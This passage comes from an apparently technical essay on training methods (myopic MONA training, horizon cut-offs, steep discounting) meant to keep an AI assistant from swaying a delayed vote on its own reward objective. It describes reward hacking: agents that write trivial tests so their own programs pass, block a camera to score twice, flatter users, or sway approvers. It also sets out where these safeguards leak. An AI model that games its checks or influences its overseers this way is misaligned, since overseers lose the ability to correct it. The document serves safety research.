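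The end of the effective lag is even harder to find. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), training may lag behind updates to the Spec, which is usually written to be zero to three months ahead of the models' present behaviour. Three months from 12 September 2025 would be mid-December, but this is a rule of thumb, not a date for any model. The Spec also includes behaviour that OpenAI's models already show. For a change of that kind, the first reward could come before the new text is published, so a lag counted from publication would give no protection.

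Test results do not show when a model picked up the revised sentences either. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering the whole Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, released before the September update, complied in 89 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, in 87 per cent. These overall scores cannot isolate the effect of a handful of revised sentences. A designer would need to test each change separately on every new version of the model.

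OpenAI can also revise the text at any time. It did so on 27 October 2025, 45 days after the September release, and again that December and the following August. The September version had expanded the guidance on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules in October 2026. OpenAI did not attribute the earlier expansion to the survey, but the reversal shows that a developer can easily repeal a rule, perhaps before every model has learned it.

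### Consultations at Anthropic and elsewhere

In 2023, Anthropic let the public shape a model more directly. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution, a set of written principles for an AI system. Anthropic then trained a new model on the result. The model was an experiment, separate from the company's products, so the participants were not deciding how a system they already used would behave. That separation matters more than the length of the delay, because a model that does not yet exist cannot talk to the people drafting its principles.

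The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has more practical force. It "directly shapes Claude's behavior" through training, according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen outside reviewers commented on it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. The reviewers gave advice, but Anthropic made the final decision. One of them, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic does not present the document as coming from the governed.

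Anthropic has continued to consult people since then. A rabbi who attended a meeting in April 2026 told The Indian Express that the company wanted feedback on the constitution from different wisdom traditions (*Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude's values*). The newspaper also reported that many participants in these meetings had to sign nondisclosure agreements covering unpublished research (*Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*). Outsiders therefore have little chance of tracing a suggestion from a meeting to a change in the constitution, let alone to a training run. Anthropic has also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they want from AI (*Public Benefit Report*, 2026), but that is a much broader question than how to score a model's answers.

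More developers now publish documents of this kind, though *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on how to write them. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, the research organisation GovAI recommends that developers report how well a model follows each behaviour in its specification, both at release and afterwards. These reports would help to date the end of an effective lag. To date the beginning, a developer would also have to record the last day on which any person or AI system could still alter the specification or the training data based on it.

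## Training the agent on immediate reward only

The lag must be very long for a patient agent because later rewards still carry some weight. Developers can remove that weight by training the agent with myopic optimization, which reinforces each action only by its immediate reward. This is equivalent to a discount factor of 0 or a horizon of 1. For an agent trained this way, a lag of one step works as well as a lag of ten years.

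The table compares the two kinds of training for an action at step t, where rₜ is the reward at that step. The figures are for the city's assistant at γ = 0.99, if it spends voting day campaigning and the result takes effect 30 days later.

| | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity that training maximizes | rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … | rₜ |
| Points lost on voting day | 6 | 6 |
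| Value of the easier objective from day 30 | 296 | not counted |
| Net gain from campaigning | 290 | −6 |

The developer lets the agent act for many steps and records the rewards. Ordinary training credits each action with its own reward and the rewards that came after it. Myopic training splits the record into single steps and credits each action only with the reward from its own step. The points the assistant earns after day 30 still reinforce the answers that earned them, but they no longer reinforce the campaign on day 0. The assistant may know that a ratings victory would make its later work easier, but the knowledge brings no reward because training never credits a campaign for the victory.

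Myopic training takes away a reason to campaign. It supplies a reason against campaigning only to the extent that campaigning loses points on the day. A warm phrase about ratings that loses nothing leaves the score exactly where it was, so the assistant has no incentive either to add it or to leave it out. (An operator who keeps whichever trained version scores best over a year would also bring the later rewards back by another route.)

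### Approval in place of foresight

A myopic assistant also has no reason to do useful work whose benefits come later. Suppose the city's schools change their admission deadlines. The assistant could spend an hour checking every school's page, which would lose it 1 point today but improve its answers for a month. Myopic training discourages this check for the same reason it discourages the campaign.

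Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a remedy called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, add an approval reward, which an overseer gives at once for how useful an action looks for the future. At each step, the agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

r_MONA = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward from the task and rᴬ is the approval reward. If the overseers think that checking the deadlines is worth 3 points, the check earns −1 + 3 = 2 and training reinforces it. If they see no use in a day of campaigning, the campaign still earns −6. The overseers may look as far ahead as they like, but they must not base the approval on what the action actually led to.

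The method targets what the paper calls multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring highly in a way the designers would not want, and it is multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Steering a delayed vote fits this definition because campaigning only loses the assistant points until it collects the easier points.

An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. According to Theorem 3.1 in the paper, a MONA agent choosing its action at step t has a control incentive over the present state sₜ and the two present rewards, but over no later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from step t to the end of the run.

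The proof uses a causal influence diagram, which has arrows running from each decision to the things it affects. Everitt and others had earlier proved that an agent has a control incentive over something exactly when a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through that thing, to a reward the agent is optimizing. A campaign on day 0 affects the votes, the votes determine the objective on day 30, and the objective determines the reward on day 30. All these arrows remain under MONA, but on day 0 the agent no longer optimizes the reward on day 30, so this path no longer creates a control incentive.

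The theorem is about incentives, and an agent can behave badly even without an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may already have a "character" that leads it to pursue goals its reinforcement learning never encouraged. A myopic agent can also take the first step of a longer scheme by chance, because that step earns a high immediate reward. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such schemes, but they could not prove that myopic optimization rules out any class of these schemes.

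### An agent that writes its own tests

In the paper's experiment that most resembles a vote on an objective, an agent helps set the standard for its own later work. In the first of two steps, the agent read a programming problem in ordinary English and wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. In the second step, it wrote a program to solve the problem.

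A separate, fixed language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for whether the inputs were valid and the outputs correct. Its instructions did not include checking whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. This score counted ten times as much as the tests' score.

The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model that was already good at problems like these. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" and asked for an incorrect solution. They trained it on 649 problems and evaluated it on another 500. Each problem came with ten to twenty independent tests, which measured whether the programs really worked. The researchers ran ordinary training and MONA with ten random seeds each. Both methods used the same rewards, and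 the quality score for the agent's tests served as the approval. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the agent's tests with the reward that the program earned in the second step.

Both agents wrote better programs after 300 to 400 training steps, although the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times, followed by a program that passed it without solving the problem. For example, when asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later, it settled on programs that always returned the same value. The ordinary agent earned more of the measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on the independent tests. Farquhar and colleagues checked that both agents had tried such schemes during training, but only ordinary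 training reinforced them.

Writing the tests resembles voting on the objective with a lag of one step, because the agent's first action determines how its next one is scored. But the agent wrote its tests alone, whereas the city's assistant would have to persuade people. The experiment therefore supports the claim that myopic training stops an agent from lowering its own standard, but it did not test how easily an agent can sway voters.

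It is also unclear how much of the result came from the myopia. In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, why the MONA agent did not write trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner replied that the model did not tend to write them at the start and that myopic training did not push it towards them. The scoring model probably also gave thorough tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not try a version that rewarded correctness alone.

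The approvers should therefore lower the assistant's rating at least slightly when it steers a vote. If they rate a slanted description of the ballot as highly as a neutral one, which one the assistant gives depends on its habits from earlier training.

### Where the approval comes from

Basing approval on outcomes can undo the benefit of myopic training. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with an agent that was supposed to summarize a loan application and then accept or reject it without using the applicant's nationality. When approval came from a language model that read only the summary, MONA produced decisions that did not depend on nationality. The team then based approval on simulated outcomes. A fixed copy of the model made a decision from the agent's summary, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. Nationality affected the decisions again, even though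 the optimization was still myopic.

Because of the simulation, the reward for the first step already included the later reward. The same would happen if the city's operator simulated the next 200 days after each action and awarded the extra points as approval. With a lag of 30 days, a successful campaign would then earn the assistant a net 674 points on voting day, as much as an undiscounted agent with a 200-day horizon gains under ordinary training.

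Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The middle column of the table applies them to the city.

| Basis of the approval | In the city | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| How the overseers would finish the task themselves | Staff ask whether the action would help them answer residents | Limits the agent to plans that the overseers could carry out |
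| The overseers' own estimate of the action's value | Staff ask whether it will help the assistant answer residents | Overseers can misjudge |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders bet on the assistant's future score | Traders may foresee a high score without revealing that a steered vote causes it |
| A simulation that the overseers finish | Staff take over from the assistant in a simulated city | The agent may nudge the overseers into completing its scheme |
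| A simulation that the agent finishes | The assistant carries on in a simulated city | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The real outcome | The operator waits and adds up the points | Identical to ordinary training |

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan they could not have made. They also used it in their main experiments with language models.

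The city would have to word the approvers' question carefully. If it asks how many points an action will earn the assistant, an honest approver has to count the easier points the assistant would earn if ratings won the vote, and so may reward a campaign for ratings. If it asks how much the action will help the assistant to be accurate over the coming year, an honest approver may reward a campaign for accuracy, since the assistant will try harder to be accurate if that side wins. It would be safer to ask how useful the action would be if the present objective stayed in force whatever the residents decided, because a campaign for either side would then be worth nothing.

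This precaution also affects MONA's performance guarantee. The paper proves that if the approval equals the total reward expected when an expert takes over after the action, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, as judged by the measured reward. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent. But an expert who takes over after a campaign has swayed the city's voters also gets the easier objective, so approval calculated this way would reward the campaign. The city can keep the guarantee only for a version of the task in which the objective never changes.

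### Influence that pays at once

Myopic training does not remove any incentive that acts within a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent could still write a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected output. The length penalty was partly meant to discourage this. MONA also cannot fix sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Under the ratings objective, flattering a resident raises the day's score immediately. If flattered residents then vote to keep the ratings objective, the assistant has influenced the vote without any incentive to do so.

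The length of a step therefore matters. According to Farquhar and colleagues, it should be safely shorter than the time the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. For a vote, it must also be shorter than the effective lag. In the earlier example, a warning on day 89 leads the operator to postpone the switch to accuracy due on day 90. With one-day steps, the extra points arrive in a later step and do not reinforce the warning. If the developer instead rewards the assistant once a week for that week's points, and the week runs from day 85 to day 91, the warning earns 8 extra points within its own step.

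Developers may already train many chatbots in nearly this way. As Lindner told Filan, they typically optimize a single response at a time when they train a model on human feedback. The model has more incentive to set up later rewards when its training tasks take hours or days and developers score only the final result.

A short horizon can also create harmful influence that a longer one would prevent. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system can show users clickbait, which earns more reward at first but disillusions them and lowers later reward. A system that maximizes only immediate reward shows clickbait every time, whereas one with a longer horizon avoids it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

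The city's assistant could do something similar under the ratings objective by promising residents that their benefit claims will succeed. Suppose the promise raises its score from 10 to 11 today, but disappointed residents lower it to 8 on each of the next two days. The promise then gains 1 point over a one-day horizon but loses 3 over a three-day horizon. An approval reward can correct this if the approvers foresee the disappointment and deduct more than 1 point for the promise.

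### When the approvers are the problem

Approval rewards also give the agent a reason to influence the approvers. By Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent has a control incentive over its present approval reward, so it gains by making an action look more useful than it is. For example, the assistant might present a one-sided leaflet about the ballot as voter education, and if the approvers believe this, they reward the assistant immediately.

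Approvers may also understand what the assistant is doing and like it. Officials who find the human checkers expensive might want the ratings objective to win. If they award 7 points of approval for a day of campaigning, the assistant makes a net gain of 1 point that day. The lag makes no difference, because the approval arrives before the votes are counted. A warm phrase loses only 0.01 points, so slightly more approval than that would be enough to encourage it. The city could guard against this by choosing approvers from more than one side and by giving no approval for anything that concerns the ballot.

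### What myopic training may cost

An agent that learns only plans its overseers understand will miss good plans they don't understand. For example, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a MONA agent would probably not have learned Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure that a MONA agent would have missed it, because the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it.

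The quality of the approval may matter more in practice than the rare brilliant move. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced ideal approval with approval from a trained classifier, using a small grid world from the original paper. The best agent trained this way never hacked its reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases, compared with 99.9 per cent under ideal approval. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original work, and attributes the shortfall to too little optimization. The pilot therefore does not show how well learned approval could work with full training.

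Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought monitoring and correcting bad behaviour would probably be enough. They made an exception for safety properties where even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable. A binding vote on an AI's objective might well qualify, since a city that later discovers the AI steered the vote cannot easily tell how its residents would otherwise have voted.

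### Ngo's case against myopic training

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes the overseer's job much harder and has no clear safety benefit. If an agent sends an email under ordinary training, the overseer can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, and the training algorithm assigns credit to the earlier action. Under myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email before anyone has answered it. Training AlphaGo this way would have required someone to understand the merits of its moves first.

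Overseers could wait to see what happens and then approve each action separately. Ngo thought this was a promising compromise, but that it leaves more room for manipulation. In the city, approvers who rate the assistant's voting-day actions a month later already know who won, and may credit the assistant for a result they like.

Ngo also argued that myopic training does not make an agent think myopically. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s, and let s′ be the state that follows. An ordinary agent would learn the same behaviour from the reward

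R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The ordinary agent adds to this reward the discounted value of the best it can do from s′, which is γ max M(s′, a′). The two terms cancel and leave M(s, a). If approval depends on long-run consequences, both agents do well by reasoning about those consequences.

As Ngo acknowledged, the equivalence holds only if the agent cannot influence the training process. A vote that sets the objective breaks this condition. Ngo doubted that the exception mattered much for tampering with computer code, which an agent is unlikely to discover by accident. But an assistant that regularly talks with voters will come across small ways of swaying them, and ordinary training would reinforce each one that made reward easier to earn.

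Ngo took manipulation of people more seriously, but thought that capable myopic agents would be just as prone to it. For example, an agent might write a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book. If it contains persuasive propaganda in favour of AI, the supervisor may be won over by imagining it, and reward the paragraph that leads there. A supervisor who cannot predict the book in that much detail is safe from the propaganda, but also cannot train the agent to carry out plans that depend on such details.

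Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking, but still defended the training. Shah argued that a small mistake in an ordinary reward can make a disastrous plan optimal, because the agent searches the whole future for ways to exploit the mistake. This is much less likely to happen with a small mistake in approval, because people would have to approve of the disastrous plan step by step.

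Lindner conceded to Filan that the best possible policy under myopic training might still manipulate the supervisor, but said training is unlikely to find that policy because nothing rewards the early steps towards it unless they happen to look good. Filan gave the counterexample of an AI that makes chemicals and by chance produces one that leaves its supervisor slightly woozy and pleased. If the supervisor foresees being pleased and approves for that reason, each step towards a stronger drug earns more approval. Lindner accepted the example and said the problem was that the approval was based partly on the later outcome. They agreed that the danger is greatest when an approver can foresee a good result but not the bad means that produce it. Lindner thought this was less common than foreseeing both or neither.

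The strength of Ngo's argument depends on the task. The city's assistant mostly answers short questions, and its approvers can judge an answer about school places without thinking about the next election. If the city also asked it to draft a ten-year housing plan, the approvers would have to look years ahead, past several votes, and would find it much harder to tell a good plan from one that gets the assistant an easier objective.

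## Cutting the horizon off before the update takes effect

A less drastic fix than myopic training is to let the assistant plan several days ahead, but never as far as the day when the vote's result could affect its score. The designer sets a horizon no longer than the effective lag, which is counted from the last chance to change the result.

Suppose the effective lag is 30 days and the horizon is 20 days. On voting day, the assistant counts its rewards from day 0 to day 19, and earlier votes have already settled the objective for those days. The same is true whenever it plans again, because nothing it does on a given day can change the objective for the next 30 days. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the process is uninfluenceable within that window, since the objective depends only on votes that the assistant can no longer affect. The vote remains as riggable as before over the whole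 run, but a day of campaigning loses the assistant 6 points and gains it none within its horizon.

### A fixed number of steps

Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA, their method of training on immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, that has such a cut-off. They call it M-step myopia. At step t, the agent chooses the action that maximizes the expected value of

rᴵ(t) + γrᴵ(t + 1) + … + γᴹrᴵ(t + M) + rᴬ(t + M + 1),

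where rᴵ is the task reward and rᴬ is the approval reward. The agent counts its own task rewards as far as step t + M, and the approval stands in for whatever comes later.

The formula contains M + 1 task rewards, but the paper's gridworld code counts only M, so in the code M = 1 means plain MONA. This difference matters when the horizon is close to the lag. With an effective lag of 30 days, all the task rewards in the formula come before the new objective takes effect if M is at most 29. But at M = 29 the approval is for an action on day 30, when the new objective is already in force, so M = 28 is safer.

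A hard cut-off gives nearby rewards a high weight and rewards beyond it none. A discount fades smoothly, so it cannot shrink the weight of day 30 without also shrinking that of day 10. The table compares a 20-day cut-off, with no discounting, to two discount factors with no cut-off. The lag is 30 days, and a day of campaigning is certain to cause a permanent switch to ratings. The useful work is checking the schools' admission deadlines, which loses the assistant 1 point today and gains it, say, 0.1 points on each of the next 30 days.

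| | 20-day cut-off | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain from checking the deadlines | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Net gain from campaigning | −6 | 11.2 | −4.3 |

With the cut-off, the assistant checks the deadlines and leaves the vote alone. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 instead, which gives an effective horizon of 20 days, it checks the deadlines but also sways the vote. At γ = 0.9 it does neither. A discount factor between about 0.915 and 0.928 would produce the same behavior as the cut-off, but the designer would have to choose a value in that narrow range. If the assistant found a way to sway the vote that lost it nothing, it would gain a little from doing so at any discount factor above 0, but nothing with the cut-off.

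### Later actions have later horizons

A vote can affect a reward by changing the objective that scores it or by changing what the assistant does while it waits for the update. The case for the cut-off assumes that only the first is possible. The plan the assistant makes on day 0 ends on day 19, but by day 18 its plan extends to day 37.

Suppose that ratings wins the vote on day 0, and that the assistant can survey residents about the answers they like only on day 18. The survey takes the whole day, so it loses the assistant 6 points under the accuracy objective, but it adds 1 point a day once the ratings objective is in force. On day 18, the assistant counts eight days under the ratings objective, so the survey gains it a net 2 points and it goes ahead. On day 0, however, it counts the loss on day 18 and none of the days that benefit. It therefore counts a win for ratings as a loss of 6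 points, and it gains by talking residents out of ratings if doing so loses it fewer than 6 points. The cut-off removes the incentive to campaign for the easier objective but creates a smaller incentive to campaign against it.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this coupling, in which rewards beyond the cut-off shape the agent's later actions, which in turn affect the rewards before the cut-off. They say the impact is hard to predict but probably more benign than that of straightforward long-horizon optimization.

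A horizon of no more than half the lag removes the direct effect but leaves an indirect one. With a horizon of 15 days, the plan the assistant makes on day 0 ends on day 14, and the assistant first counts a day under the new objective on day 16. On day 14, however, it counts rewards up to day 28, which its own later preparations for the new objective may lower. It may therefore use day 14, which is part of the plan it made on day 0, to prevent those preparations. A chain like this can reach back across any lag unless the horizon is a single step. But each link requires the agent to foresee its own later behaviour and be able to change it, so a long chain should matter much less than a direct incentive.

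Whether an agent anticipates the survey also depends on the algorithm. The paper's gridworld code plans as if all later actions in the window will serve today's plan, so a planner of that kind would never anticipate the survey. An agent trained on records of its past actions would learn to anticipate it, because the records include the loss on day 18.

### Value estimates that reach past the cut-off

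Many training algorithms add up the rewards over a number of steps, then add an estimate of all the rewards the agent will get afterwards. The estimate usually comes from a second model, which learns from past rewards. Using this estimate speeds up training, but it can also lead the agent to take account of rewards that come after the cut-off.

The next table shows the effect for the assistant with γ = 0.99, a 20-day cut-off, a 30-day lag and a campaign that is certain to cause a permanent switch. All figures are values on day 0.

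| | No campaign | Campaign | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards on days 0 to 19 | 109.3 | 103.3 | −6.0 |
| Accurate estimate of rewards from day 20 | 490.7 | 786.6 | 295.9 |
| Total | 600.0 | 889.9 | 289.9 |

If training uses only the first row, the assistant does not campaign. If it adds the estimate, campaigning brings a net 290 points, the same as with no cut-off. By day 20 the residents have voted, and the second model has learned that high scores follow when a switch to ratings is pending, so the assistant never has to look as far as day 30.

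Even a poor estimate is enough to cause the problem, because campaigning becomes worthwhile once the estimate reflects a little over 2 per cent of the true difference between the two outcomes. The loan experiment showed that approval based on later rewards causes the same problem, even at a horizon of one step.

The simplest fix is to end each training episode at the cut-off and count no rewards after it, so the second model can't learn from them. Hiding the result of the vote from that model is less reliable, because the model may infer it from residents' questions.

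### Goals that outlast the episode

Ending the episode early does not determine what the agent learns to want. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs might behave well in training to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". An intuitive episode is any natural unit that developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivized episode is the period over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. A developer who cuts the training record into 20-day pieces has chosen an intuitive episode, but the incentivized episode may be longer.

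Carlsmith illustrates this with an agent that can either take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If training really stopped at the end of each day, the agent would learn to take the point. Krueger and colleagues tested this with simple agents in 2020. A basic policy-gradient algorithm, which reinforces actions in proportion to the reward that follows, learned to take the point. But Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, sometimes learned to give the points away about 90 per cent of the time, even when it ignored future episodes.

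Carlsmith's explanation is that an agent that gave yesterday starts today with 10 extra points, and if it gives again, giving gets the credit for those points. In the city, an assistant that often praised the ratings objective would spend more of its days under that objective, and a running average might credit the praise with the higher scores.

Even when the two kinds of episode coincide, the agent may learn a goal that extends beyond the episode. A model that earns reward for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, since that goal can earn the same reward in training as wanting coins only within the ten minutes. Carlsmith suggests that goals may not come with time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem might still care afterwards whether anybody solves it.

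However, training penalizes a long-term goal whenever the model gives up reward within the episode to pursue it. A model that spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem someday would score badly. How far this protects a vote depends on how much reward the model loses by trying to influence it. Training would penalize a day of campaigning, which loses 6 points, but would have almost no effect on a warm phrase that loses 0.01.

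Developers can further discourage long-term planning by offering the model chances to give up present reward for later reward and penalizing it when it accepts. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model understands its own training. After that, a model with a long-term goal might refuse the trade to prevent training from changing that goal.

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that agents trained with longer horizons keep working for longer, even on tasks where this does harm. On one task, an agent succeeded in five of eight attempts, while an agent trained with twice the horizon succeeded in three and took nearly twice as many rounds. The longer-horizon agent often had a working program, noticed a minor formatting flaw, and then broke the program or got stuck in a loop trying to fix the flaw. This evidence is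 indirect because it concerns persistence within a task, not goals that outlast it, but it suggests that habits from long-horizon training can survive where a shorter horizon would be enough.

### What happened in Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues tested different cut-offs in Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four grid world with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera faces the hole from the other end of the row and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and score twice.

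Blocking the camera resembles steering a delayed vote, because the agent gives up a little now and makes points easier to earn later. The researchers varied the horizon from one step to the full 50. They based the approval on the value of a policy that pushes one box in as intended. With accurate approval, a one-step agent did what the designers wanted, and agents with longer horizons increasingly blocked the camera.

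When the researchers added random noise to the approval, short-sighted agents often failed at the task and needed a longer horizon to do it well. Even with a lot of noise, there was still a horizon at which the agent performed strongly and left the camera alone. Agents with no approval at all also needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval.

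In another version, the boxes were partly see-through and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it started to cheat. A lag has a similar effect on a vote because it puts more steps between the campaign and the reward. Farquhar and colleagues warn that designers will not normally know how many steps a hack takes and should estimate cautiously. A city with a delayed vote can get that number from the effective lag, but only if it has found every late opportunity to change the result.

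The researchers also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera. It unlearned this behaviour in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the intended one. This is encouraging for an operator who wants to shorten an existing system's horizon, although a behaviour learned in a sixteen-square grid may be much easier to remove than one learned by a language model.

Heath tested learned approval in the same grid world in March 2026. The table gives the share of runs that ended in each behaviour.

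| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Google DeepMind released with its code, so they confirm the published contrast but are not a fresh replication. The last row is the best of Heath's own short pilot runs, in which approval was one classifier's estimate that the agent was behaving as intended, minus another's estimate that it was hacking. None of the agents with learned approval started hacking, with a horizon of either one step or four. But most failed at the task, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

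### Long tasks and long horizons

An agent with a cut-off misses good plans whose rewards arrive after it, and it misses more of them as developers give agents longer tasks. Farquhar and colleagues generally expect a longer horizon to produce a more powerful agent, but there are exceptions. In one of their small examples, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91, because the plan that looks better over two steps leads to a heavy loss later.

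METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of the evaluation organisation's measurements, gives the best-known horizon figures. It defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the agent should succeed half the time. The figure measures task difficulty, not how far ahead the agent counts its rewards or how long it runs, which is typically several times less than the expert's time.

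By this measure, the tasks have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is rough, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that by May 2026 METR regarded measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and that it added much longer tasks in November.

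OpenAI's internal figures show a similar trend. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

Even so, these tasks are short compared with a 30-day lag. If an agent receives its reward when it finishes a task, its horizon only has to reach the end of that task. A 20-day cut-off leaves room for 40 12-hour tasks, even if the agent works at human speed. According to Cotra, task length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that rate, a single task would fill the 20 days about three years after Opus 4.6, or sooner if growth has sped up, as Cotra thought possible, and later if agents keep working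 faster than people.

Such projections are uncertain because multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

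Developers are nonetheless training agents for longer tasks. *KLong* (2026) presents an agent trained for what it calls extremely long-horizon tasks. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) observes that deployed agents still work within a single episode and then stop until a person restarts them, and proposes a design that would let them keep working.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that a system can have long-term memory without ever facing a long task, if it only carries users' preferences from one short exchange to the next. The city's assistant might likewise remember a resident's opinions for years, and so be well placed to sway the next vote, while its horizon stayed at 20 days.

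An assistant that mostly answers questions would lose very little from a 20-day cut-off. The cut-off would affect the ten-year housing plan most, because nearly all of the plan's rewards would arrive later and only the approvers could tell the assistant whether the plan was good.

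## Making the agent discount the future more steeply

Instead of cutting the horizon off, a designer can lower the discount factor γ until steering the vote is no longer worthwhile.

### Choosing γ for a given lag

Take again the agent that gains 1 point per step from the easier objective and gives up 5 points to steer the vote. With a lag of 30 steps and a permanent switch, the net-gain formula puts the break-even point where

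γ³⁰/(1 − γ) = 5.

γ can't be isolated algebraically, but it can be found quickly by trial and error. The left side is 7.3 at γ = 0.96 and 4.3 at γ = 0.95, and it equals 5 at about γ = 0.953. Below that value, steering leaves the agent worse off. The drawback is that at γ = 0.953 a reward 100 steps away keeps only 0.8 per cent of its weight.

If the easier objective were worth 100 points per step instead of 1, γ would have to fall to about 0.85. The table shows how large the gain can be at different discount factors before a 30-step lag no longer deters the agent from steering, assuming steering still loses it 5 points.

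| γ | Effective horizon | Largest gain per step that the lag deters | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.07 points | 90% | 37% |
| 0.953 | 21 steps | 1 point | 62% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 12 points | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.85 | 7 steps | 98 points | 20% | 0.00001% |

A discount therefore protects the vote only against prizes up to a certain size, which the designer has to guess in advance and can get badly wrong. In the city, where the day's score is the average of the residents' ratings, any γ below 0.928 protects the vote. If the officials who write the scoring rule used the sum instead, then with 100 rated conversations a day the assistant would earn about 1,000 points a day under ratings, and γ would have to be 0.80 or less. At γ = 0.9, which was safe under the average, a day of campaigning would now bring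 a net 415 points. A cap on the daily score would prevent this particular mistake.

Deterring persuasion that takes little effort requires a lower γ, just as it required a longer lag. A day of campaigning that raises the chance of a ratings victory by 0.2 stops being worthwhile for the agent at γ = 0.960, but the warm phrase remains worthwhile until γ falls to 0.939.

Like myopic training, a steep discount discourages useful work along with campaigning. Suppose the city will launch a new benefits system in 30 days. If the assistant spends today studying the new system, the assistant loses 6 points now and earns 4 extra points a day from the launch onwards. A successful campaign offers the assistant exactly the same trade-off, so any γ that deters one deters the other. An overseer's approval could restore the assistant's reason to study.

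### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Multiplying a reward's weight by γ at every step is called exponential, or geometric, discounting. People seem to discount differently. Many experiments fit a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward t days away has the weight

1/(1 + kt),

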